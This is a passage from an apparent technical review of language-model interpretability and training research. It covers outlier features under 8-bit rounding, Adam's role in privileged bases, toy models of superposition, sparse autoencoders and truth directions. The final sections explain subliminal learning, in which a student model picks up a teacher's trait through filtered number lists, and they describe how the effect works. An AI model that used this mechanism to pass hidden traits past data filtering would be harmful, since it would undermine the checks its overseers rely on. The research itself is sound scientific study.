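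When training had no limit on the size of single steps, 8-bit rounding lowered average accuracy on eight tasks by 1.36 per cent at a weight decay of 0.001 and by 0.09 per cent at 0.1. Gradient clipping, which imposes such a limit, removed the drop even at the lower weight decay. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, made little difference at a rate of 0.1, but at 0.8 rounding lowered accuracy by 0.57 per cent.

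The number format used in training also mattered. Of two common 16-bit formats, bf16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes than fp16 but is less precise. The worst combination was fp16 with a weight decay of 0.01, which lost 1.73 per cent, while bf16 with the same weight decay lost nothing. This may help explain the difference between OPT, which Meta trained in fp16, and BLOOM, which was trained in bf16.

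Ahmadian and colleagues then trained a 52-billion-parameter model with the best recipe: high weight decay, gradient clipping, no dropout and bf16. Its average score was 77.31 before rounding and 77.39 after. OPT-66B, the nearest OPT model in size, had lost about 42 per cent. Large models can therefore avoid the problem, so 6.7 billion parameters is not a general threshold.

The ablations do not fully explain why OPT failed, because none of the changes reproduced anything like its collapse. Rounding degraded even the worst 6-billion-parameter recipe by less than 2 per cent. The study also measured damage from rounding rather than outlier features themselves. By the definition of Dettmers and colleagues, none of the 6-billion-parameter variants had any outlier features. When Ahmadian and colleagues lowered the required magnitude from 6 to 4.2, the worst recipe had six outlier features and the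 other variants still had none. Other ways of counting showed no clear relation to the damage.

### The Adam optimiser

None of this explains why large values gather in particular channels. In principle, one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that computes almost the same thing. No channel should then be special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why some are. They confidently ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors, and provisionally blamed Adam, the optimiser that computes the weight updates in most language models. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a follow-up to their work on a 200-million-parameter model, explains the argument with a thought experiment. Suppose we rotate a network's parameters, train it, and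 undo the rotation. Plain gradient descent moves the weights by $-\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. The gradient rotates along with the weights, so we end up with the same network as without the rotation. Adam instead moves each weight by

$$\Delta w_i=-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\varepsilon},$$

where $m_i$ and $v_i$ are running averages of that weight's gradient and of its square. Because Adam rescales each weight separately, the result depends on the choice of axes, and in the residual stream the axes are the channels. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the divisor more similar for all weights and brings Adam closer to plain gradient descent.

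He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, tested this idea in small models, mostly with about 130 million parameters. They needed a measure that works at that size and chose kurtosis. If $s_j$ is the root mean square of channel $j$ over all tokens,

$$\mathrm{Kurt}=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\bigl(\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2\bigr)^2}.$$

The kurtosis equals 1 if all channels are equally large and approaches $d$ if one dominates. Unlike the definition of Dettmers and colleagues, it needs no threshold. But it doesn't distinguish outlier features from massive activations. In a model with 4,096 channels and values near 1, a single value of 3,000 at one of 2,048 tokens gives a kurtosis of about 1,100.

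He and colleagues compared Adam with SOAP, an optimiser that rotates the parameters, applies Adam in the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back. They also built a transformer block without the usual normalisation steps. It scales down what each part adds to the residual stream and normalises queries and keys to keep training stable. The table gives results for models with 125 million parameters. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above, except that SOAP uses the original $\varepsilon$.

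| Training | Standard block: kurtosis | Perplexity | After 8-bit rounding | New block: kurtosis | Perplexity | After 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.01 |
| No dropout | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 | 7.1 | 15.15 | 15.78 |
| Higher learning rate | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Larger $\varepsilon$ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 | 6.0 | 14.89 | 15.62 |
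| SOAP instead of Adam | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

Either change prevents most of the damage, and the two together work best. He and colleagues conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalisation and Adam. This is compatible with the finding of Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, because Adam could make the channels special and normalisation could then make their values grow. Simpler versions of normalisation, including one with no learned constants, did not prevent outliers. The results for SOAP are limited because kurtosis was measured only across channels. Large values could persist along other directions in the residual stream, though they would do less harm to compression there.

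The table also shows that the effect does not require billions of parameters. A model less than a third the size of the one Ahmadian and colleagues had abandoned lost far more from rounding than any of their 6-billion-parameter variants. Part of the reason is that the rounding methods differed. Ahmadian and colleagues calculated a separate scale for every token, while He and colleagues estimated the range of values in advance from sample texts. Whether a small model reproduces this problem therefore depends on how it was trained and how the problem is measured, as well as on its size.

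Ahmadian and colleagues found that dropout rates of 0.4 and 0.8 made rounding more harmful, but they saw practically no difference between 0 and 0.1. Their result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding here that removing dropout raised kurtosis.

To explain how outliers grow, He and colleagues relate them to the similarity between tokens. Let $X$ contain one row for each of $n$ tokens and one column for each channel, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

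$$n^2d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X)+\sum_{i\ne j}\bigl(X^{\top}X\bigr)_{ij}^2=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}\bigl(XX^{\top}\bigr)_{\alpha\beta}^2 .$$

The right-hand side measures how similar the tokens' vectors are. It is $nd^2$ if they are all at right angles and equally long, and $n^2d^2$ if they are identical. As tokens become more alike, the left-hand side must also grow, but the growth could come from correlations between channels instead of kurtosis, so the identity alone does not prove that outliers will appear. But in a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer whose kurtosis exceeded 1,000 also had the most similar tokens, with an average similarity above 0.8. A massive activation at one token could not have made the average similarity that high, so this layer must have had large values at most tokens.

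He and colleagues finally trained models with 7 billion parameters, just above the supposed threshold, on 6 billion tokens each. Average kurtosis exceeded 600 with the standard block and stayed below 10 with the new one, at about the same loss. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ in the standard model also kept kurtosis below 10, but the model learned much more slowly. The comparison between blocks confirms what the small models showed about normalisation, and the result for $\varepsilon$ supports the case against Adam. They didn't test SOAP, the most effective change of optimiser at 125 million parameters, at 7 billion.

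Chavan and colleagues studied outliers in three image models, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, and found more severe outliers in the more extensively trained models. They traced the outliers to the largest singular values of the weight matrices, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along the directions it amplifies most. In the ninth layer, the most amplified direction accounted for 18 per cent of the largest activation in CLIP and 88 per cent in SigLIP2. The researchers attribute the outliers to long training with Adam, but the three models also differ in their data and training objectives, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training length.

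As a remedy, they penalised the largest singular values during fine-tuning, which improved accuracy after 4-bit rounding by up to 7 per cent. Switching a pretrained SigLIP2 model from Adam to Muon, an optimiser designed to avoid such imbalances, left large outliers in place. Even if Adam causes outliers during pretraining, changing the optimiser afterwards is evidently not enough to remove them.

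## Polysemantic neurons and toy models of superposition

An outlier feature is easy to find because it occupies a single channel, but most of what a network represents is harder to locate. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, in *Zoom In*. Many neurons responded to something clear, such as curves at a particular angle or the heads of dogs, but one responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and the legs of cats. When the researchers generated images to activate this neuron as strongly as possible, they saw whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it was not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. They called such neurons *polysemantic*.

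Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

InceptionV1 also provided a hint about why such neurons form. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't be due to difficulty in telling them apart. Olah and colleagues called this *superposition* and suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same place.

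Language models seem to have even fewer neurons with a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Large language models can also output facts about many little-known people, probably more people than the models have neurons.

Testing the idea requires knowing how many features a network represents. (A feature here is a property of the input, not an oversized channel.) Nobody knows this for a real network, so researchers at Anthropic built a toy model in which they chose the features themselves.

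### Compressing features into fewer dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave a network $n$ numbers, each standing for one feature. A feature is zero most of the time. With probability $p$ it is active and takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the $n$ numbers into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then reconstruct them:

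$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b).$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$, and $b$ is a learned constant for each output. Training minimises

$$L=\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2,$$

averaged over the inputs, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The $n$ numbers play the part of an imagined larger network that has a separate neuron for every feature.

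With two dimensions for five features of differing importance, the network stored more features when they were active less often. When they were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was active 20 per cent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 10 per cent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

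A network without the ReLU never does this. Its loss behaves roughly like

$$\sum_i I_i\bigl(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\bigr)^2+\sum_{i\ne j}I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2 .$$

Storing another feature lowers the first sum. But once all dimensions are in use, the new feature's direction must overlap with those of other features, which raises the second sum by at least as much as the first falls. Elhage and colleagues call the second sum interference.

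The ReLU makes some interference free. If only feature $i$ is active, with value 1, the second sum becomes

$$\sum_{j\ne i}I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2 .$$

The ReLU sets negative overlaps to zero, so they no longer add to the loss, and a slightly negative $b_j$ can cancel small positive ones. This only works well when few features are active together. Otherwise several overlaps add up, or one active feature weakens another. As $p$ gets smaller, inputs with a single active feature account for a growing share of the loss, and interference from superposition adds less error.

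### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case can be worked out by hand. Take two equally important features, one dimension and no bias.

With $W=(1,0)$, the network reproduces $x_1$ perfectly and always outputs zero for $x_2$. The second feature is active with probability $p$, and the average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so dropping the feature gives an expected squared error of $p/3$.

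With $W=(1,-1)$, both features share the dimension in opposite directions, and the outputs are

$$x'_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad x'_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

The inputs (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.5) give $h=0.8$ and $h=-0.5$, and both come back unchanged. Only inputs with both features active cause errors. The input (0.8, 0.5) gives $h=0.3$ and comes back as (0.3, 0), so each output is off by 0.5, the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/6. Both features are active with probability $p^2$, so the average squared error from sharing, summed over the two outputs, is $p^2/3$.

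At $p=0.1$, dropping a feature gives a loss of 0.033, while sharing gives a loss of 0.0033, a tenth as much. Without the ReLU, sharing would give a loss of $2p/3$, twice as much as dropping.

If the second feature has a lower importance $I$, dropping it costs only $Ip/3$, while sharing costs $(1+I)p^2/6$. Sharing is then better only if

$$p<\frac{2I}{1+I}.$$

A feature a tenth as important as the other is worth storing only if $p$ is below about 0.18. A less important feature must be rarer because storing it also interferes with the more important one.

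In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case without a bias and found another solution for common features. Both weights are about $1/\sqrt2$, so the network outputs the average of the two features for each of them. The loss is $p/3-p^2/4$, which is less than $p^2/3$ when $p$ exceeds 4/7. As features become rarer, the best solution therefore switches abruptly from averaging them to storing them in opposite directions.

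Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of importance and sparsity, and saw similarly sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, letting it share a dimension and giving it a dimension of its own. Groups at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the main results before publication. Redwood found that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions, so we shouldn't expect their exact positions to carry over to a language model.

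### Pentagons and tetrahedra

With more dimensions, the stored features form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others has $D_i=1$. In an opposite pair, each has $1/(1+1)=1/2$. In a pentagon, the squared overlaps add up to 2.5, which gives 2/5.

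Besides 1/2 and 2/5, the values clustered at 3/4 (a tetrahedron, with four features in three dimensions), 2/3 (a triangle) and 3/8 (a square antiprism, with eight features in three dimensions). Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves to minimise their energy. The resemblance arises because the loss makes equally important features of equal length act like points that repel one another.

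Real features are not all alike, so Elhage and colleagues also tried unequal ones. When they made one of five features arranged in a pentagon rarer, its neighbours moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it, and the other four features formed two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

How the network arranged features also depended on which ones occurred together. It stored features that always occurred together at right angles if there was room, and side by side otherwise. With even less room, it merged two of them into one direction. It placed features that never occurred together in opposite directions, where they can't interfere. In a network with ten dimensions and two groups of ten features, the features within each group were nearly at right angles, and almost all the overlap was between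 groups.

If each feature is active with a fixed probability $p$, the number of features the toy model can represent can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, $m$. Explanations of superposition often point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $m$, but the model can't use nearly that many because adding features also increases how many are active at once. A known result on recovering sparse signals implies that $m$ must be at least of the order of $n\,p\log(1/p)$ for $n$ features. Up to an unknown constant factor, the limit is about 4 features per dimension at $p=0.1$ and 145 at $p=0.001$.

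### From directions to neurons

The model described so far doesn't explain polysemantic neurons. As with the residual stream, one could rotate its middle layer without changing the outputs, so the layer has no neurons in any meaningful sense. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU, which acts on each number separately, to the middle layer. They also gave the network a task that requires the ReLU, which was to output the absolute value of each feature, now ranging from −1 to 1. Since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, this takes two neurons per feature. The network had only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 of its 100 features this way.

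When features were active at least 30 per cent of the time, every neuron represented a single feature. At 1 per cent, the most important features still had their own neurons, but the other neurons were highly polysemantic. At 0.1 per cent, all neurons were highly polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron seems to represent only one feature if one looks only at the inputs that activate it most, a pattern researchers had already noticed in language models.

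Polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose that exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C and D, is present each time, and that each determines a different next token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off.

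- If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. The average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx0.82$.
- If it responds to A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$.

Under the usual language-model loss, the polysemantic neuron is better, even though there is only one neuron and nothing overlaps. Under squared error, both options would have a loss of exactly 1/2. The 2022 toy model used squared error, so this problem could not have appeared in it. Its results had suggested that designing networks without superposition could make neurons interpretable, but Bricken and colleagues concluded that this would not work for language models.

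### Sparse autoencoders

The alternative is to leave the language model alone and search for its features after training. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) draws the connection to the toy model. Superposition only pays if features are rarely active, so it should be possible to write each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a much longer list. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns such a list. It approximates an activation vector $x$ as

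$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,\qquad f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(x-b)+b_e\bigr),$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is its strength. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$. Without the penalty, there would be endless ways to write a vector as a sum of more directions than it has dimensions.

Bricken and colleagues chose the simplest language model that they could not decompose by other means, with one attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile. They then trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 features in detail. They argue that most of its features are interpretable, and that several respond to specific inputs and have specific effects on the output, even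 though no single neuron corresponds to them.

Anthropic soon moved to a full-size model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When they fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge, which shows that the feature affects behaviour and is more than a pattern in the data. But about 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the autoencoder's size is a poor guide to the number of features in Claude.

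Sparse autoencoders are not a fully independent check of the toy model, because they assume what the toy model predicts. They always return a list of directions that are rarely active together, even if the network organises its information differently. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, such methods can recover interpretable features even when there is no superposition.

The review also describes problems with the lists themselves:

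- Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights often have fewer than half of their features in common. Frequent features with a clear meaning are the most stable.
- A longer list can split one feature into several. A feature for "bank" may become one for investment banks and another for river banks, which is an improvement, but it may also become a set of detectors for particular words.
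- A specific feature can take over part of a general one. A feature for words that start with S may fail to respond to "short" because another feature responds to that word. Anyone who used the general feature as a detector would miss such cases.

Mathematical results on such decompositions explain part of the instability. The true list can be recovered if its directions are close enough to perpendicular. If they overlap strongly, several different lists fit the same data, and correlations between features in language models probably make strong overlap unavoidable. This difficulty doesn't arise in the toy model because the researchers know the true list in advance.

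### Practical tests in 2025 and 2026

Sparse autoencoders have had disappointing results on practical tasks, which they should help with if they find the features that a model really uses. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported trying to use them to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Simple linear classifiers trained directly on the model's activations did better, especially on kinds of request that were not in the training data. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

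Better autoencoders have not clearly solved this. Newer versions choose the active features in other ways, for example by keeping only the $k$ strongest, and reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* says these gains don't reliably improve results on practical tasks. The review recommends methods trained on labelled examples when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. It says autoencoders can still help discover features when researchers don't know what to look for. Google has released large collections of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models.

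An autoencoder's failure on a practical task is only indirect evidence about superposition. A classifier trained on examples of harmful requests can combine many features at once, so it may outperform the autoencoder even if the autoencoder's list of features is correct. A more direct test is to replace parts of a model with their reconstructions. Researchers at Anthropic did this in an 18-layer model with *cross-layer transcoders*, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict the output of every feed-forward part from features in the same and earlier layers. The altered model had the same most likely next token as the original on about half of the test prompts, so the extracted features capture a good deal of the computation but also miss much of it.

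Some groups now change the language model instead. The review describes 2026 work that fine-tunes a model together with an autoencoder whose directions must stay nearly perpendicular to one another, which gives each activation a unique description. This makes the features easier to identify, but they belong to a modified model, and researchers would still have to show that the original model uses the same ones.

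### Toy predictions in large models

Whether a language model has more features than dimensions depends on what counts as a feature. If each token in the vocabulary is a feature, the larger gpt-oss model has about seventy times as many features as dimensions, so the vectors for its tokens can't all be at right angles. For more abstract features, the lists from Claude and other models make superposition plausible, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* still calls it a hypothesis in large language models.

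The prediction that rarer features lead to more polysemantic neurons also has some support. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features such as a floppy ear are rarer than the edges that early layers detect. In language models, neurons in the first feed-forward layer are often extremely polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this layer separates the English, German and Dutch meanings of a token such as "die", and each of these meanings is rare. However, they knew of both patterns before they built the toy model and had not measured how rare the features were. Lecomte and colleagues later showed that polysemantic neurons can develop even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so counting such neurons can't settle the question.

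There is no comparable evidence of regular polytopes in large models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly peculiar to their toy model. The neatest shapes require features that are independent, equally common and equally important, and features in language are none of these. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the directions closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature include one for Alcatraz, another San Francisco landmark. This resembles the toy result that correlated features get similar directions when the model is short of dimensions. But autoencoders can also produce such neighbours by splitting one feature into several, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that large models arrange features as the toy model does.

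Some features also don't correspond to a single direction. Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions and makes it easy to count forward past Sunday. The toy model could not have produced this, because each of its features is a single number and its only task is to store those numbers.

Elhage and colleagues made other predictions that they tested only in toy models or not at all. As superposition formed, their networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. An attacker can disturb an important feature slightly through each of the many features that overlap with it. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that superposition explains adversarial examples in real networks, for which there are other good theories.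 They also expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which can have more neurons because only a fraction of them run for each token. In the toy model, individual features jumped between geometric arrangements during training, and the loss dropped with each jump. They suspected that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many such jumps, but testing this would require following individual features through closely spaced checkpoints.

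### Scaling laws from superposition

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore derived a prediction from the toy model that can be tested in large models without identifying their abstract features. The loss of language models falls as a power of their size, a regularity known as a scaling law, and they asked whether superposition could be the reason. They trained versions of the toy model with different numbers of dimensions and used weight decay to control how much superposition developed.

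With little superposition, the loss comes mainly from the features that the network drops. How fast it falls as the network gets wider then depends on how common those features are, and it follows a power law only if the frequencies of the features do too. With strong superposition, the network stores nearly all features, and the loss comes from their overlaps. For directions spread evenly through $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap is about

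$$\mathbb{E}\,(\hat W_i\cdot\hat W_j)^2\approx\frac1m .$$

The loss should therefore be proportional to $1/m$ for many different distributions of feature frequencies, so doubling the width should halve it. The trained toy models behaved this way.

To check this in language models, they treated tokens as the features and examined the readout matrices of several openly available model families. The models represented all their tokens, with overlaps of about the expected size. The part of the loss that depends on model size also fell roughly in inverse proportion to width.

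This is better evidence than the match with polysemantic neurons, because the toy model predicts a specific exponent. It is still not conclusive, because wider models in a family usually also have more layers, which could account for part of the improvement, and other theories explain scaling laws without superposition. A more decisive test would be to train language models of the same width and depth with different amounts of superposition, as the researchers did with the toy model, and see whether the loss changes as predicted.

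## Language-model behaviours rebuilt with designed training data

To find out why a language model behaves in a certain way, researchers can guess which property of its training text is responsible, then design training data in which they can vary that property. Guo and colleagues did this for attention sinks with the Bigram-Backcopy task, and Chan and colleagues did it for in-context learning with labelled drawings. If changing the property makes the behaviour appear or disappear, the property is enough to produce the behaviour in a small network trained from scratch.

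### A direction for truth

A simple linear classifier can often tell from a language model's residual stream whether a statement is true. The same direction separates true statements from false ones across topics, such as "2 + 2 = 4" from "The capital city of France is Rome". In Llama 3 8B, such a classifier is more than 95 per cent accurate in the middle and late layers, although the model was only trained to predict text.

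Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones, so a model that detects one false claim can predict that more will follow. Their evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. Two events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support, because a correct report that something did not happen is a true statement.

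Their designed data consist of four-token sequences $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. A model that has memorised the correct attributes can predict $y'$ better if it also notices whether $y$ was correct. With many possible attributes, ignoring this raises the loss on $y'$ by

$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho),$$

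which is 0.69 at $\rho=0.5$ and 0.056 at $\rho=0.99$.

Ravfogel and colleagues first trained a one-layer transformer in which attention simply averages the tokens so far and only one matrix, $W$, is learned. Let $e$ be a token's input vector and $u$ the direction that raises its logit, with all these vectors at right angles. Let $g(x)$ be the correct attribute of $x$, and $s(y)$ the subject that $y$ belongs to. After training,

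$$We_x=\beta_1u_{g(x)}-\alpha_1e_x,\qquad We_y=\alpha_2e_{s(y)}-\beta_2u_y,$$

with positive coefficients. Attention adds the two results. If $y$ is correct, then $g(x)=y$ and $s(y)=x$, so the terms cancel at least partly. If $y$ is wrong, all four remain and the vector is longer.

The normalisation step then divides the vector by its length. A component that is the same in every example, such as the one marking the token's position, is therefore larger after a true statement. If all four coefficients are 1, this component is 0.71 at a correct attribute and 0.58 at a wrong one, so a linear classifier can separate the two. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear classifier could separate them without the normalisation. The same rescaling makes the model more confident about $y'$ after a true statement, which lowers the loss.

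They then trained all the weights of a one-layer model with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and $\rho=0.99$. It memorised the facts within 1,000 batches and at first predicted the correct attribute even after a false statement. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and the model became less confident after false statements at around the same time. A run took at most half an hour, so they could easily vary $\rho$. The direction formed later when false examples were rarer, and never formed when there were none. The simplified model had predicted that it would form even then, but with trainable attention, a model trained only on true statements can learn to ignore the first statement.

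The checks in large models gave mixed results. The probability Llama 3 8B assigned to the correct answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Moving the model's residual stream along the truth direction tended to raise that probability again. This fits the idea about the data, but a model that has only learned to continue the pattern in its prompt would also give more wrong answers after false statements.

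In Pythia-6.9B, the share of facts the model had memorised rose from 0.6 per cent at step 1,000 to 65.5 per cent at step 20,000 and 87.5 per cent at the end of training. Over the same period, the truth classifier's score rose from 0.47 to 0.75 and then 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two stages overlapped much more than in the small model. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalisation creates the truth direction in Pythia, where the direction builds up gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as one possible route to such a direction. Testing the idea about the data properly would require pretraining a model on text in which true and false statements no longer cluster.

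### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out references to the trait and fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the lists. The student came to prefer owls too. They found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Li, Ying and colleagues repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-7B with cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1 per cent of answers before training and 91.1 per cent after. A control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher named the cat in 2.9 per cent of answers.

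Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how unrelated data can do this when teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ contain the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. On any inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

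$$\delta=\varepsilon J^{\top}J\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta=\varepsilon\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small step size. The student moves in the teacher's direction unless the outputs on these inputs reveal nothing of the change. If the teacher's change was itself a gradient step, $\Delta=-\eta\nabla L$, the student's step changes the teacher's loss $L$ by

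$$\nabla L\cdot\delta=-\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\le 0 .$$

The inputs don't need to be related to the trait. The argument fails if the starting weights differ, because the outputs then differ for many other reasons.

Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that this guarantee covers only the student's first step, because later steps start from other weights, where $J$ is different. In their experiments, students learned less once the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting weights.

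Cloud and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using the first ten. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although it had never trained on a digit or a label, the student recognised 55.28 per cent of real digits on average, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

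In a similar network, Li and colleagues got 75.16 per cent accuracy with shared starting weights and 9.52 per cent with different ones. Accuracy stayed at chance when they trained only the extra outputs' own weights, but reached 73.11 per cent when they trained only the layer below. The student therefore learns through the hidden layer that the extra outputs share with the digit outputs.

Kitkana and Arora tested whether the theorem's mechanism continues after the first step. At each step, they compared the gradient for matching the teacher with the gradient for recognising digits. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the similarity was positive on 78 per cent of steps. When they removed this small shared component from every update, accuracy fell to 10.14 per cent, although the student still matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before.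 This is strong evidence that the effect in the small network builds up over many slightly helpful steps.

The digit classifier also led to a prediction about language models. Noise images taught the student more than real digits did. Li and colleagues attribute this to random inputs revealing more of the teacher's changed weights. As predicted, they found more transfer in Qwen2.5-7B from number prompts (90.8 per cent of answers named the cat) and random gibberish (63.1 per cent) than from medical questions (34.3 per cent). Their explanation doesn't account for why numbers worked better than gibberish.

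### Transfer without a shared start

Transfer between language models turned out not to require a shared initialization, although the digit experiments had seemed to show that it was necessary. The theorem establishes only that a shared initialization is sufficient. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, taught animal preferences to Pythia and OLMo models and passed them on to student models through numbers. In the table, "above all controls" is the share of students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. The gain is the median increase in that probability among those students, in percentage points.

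| What teacher and student share | Pythia-160M: above all controls | Gain | OLMo-1B: above all controls | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Only the random starting weights | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Only the pretraining data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Different data means the same text in a different order for Pythia, and a different collection of text for OLMo. Only the first row meets the theorem's condition, because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights. Transfer was by far the strongest there, but it also occurred in every other row, and between Pythia and OLMo. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required training the students for so long that they got worse at predicting ordinary text.

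The theorem also does little to predict how strong the effect will be. Tang and colleagues used copies of the same Pythia-160M checkpoint as teacher and student. Although the two started with the same weights, transfer was weak until late in pretraining, when it rose sharply. By combining different checkpoints, the researchers found that the abilities to pass on a preference and to pick one up develop separately.

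In Pythia, the signal can be as simple as how often the teacher begins a list with each number. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training lists with a random draw from those frequencies. The new lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in Pythia-160M, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo-1B.

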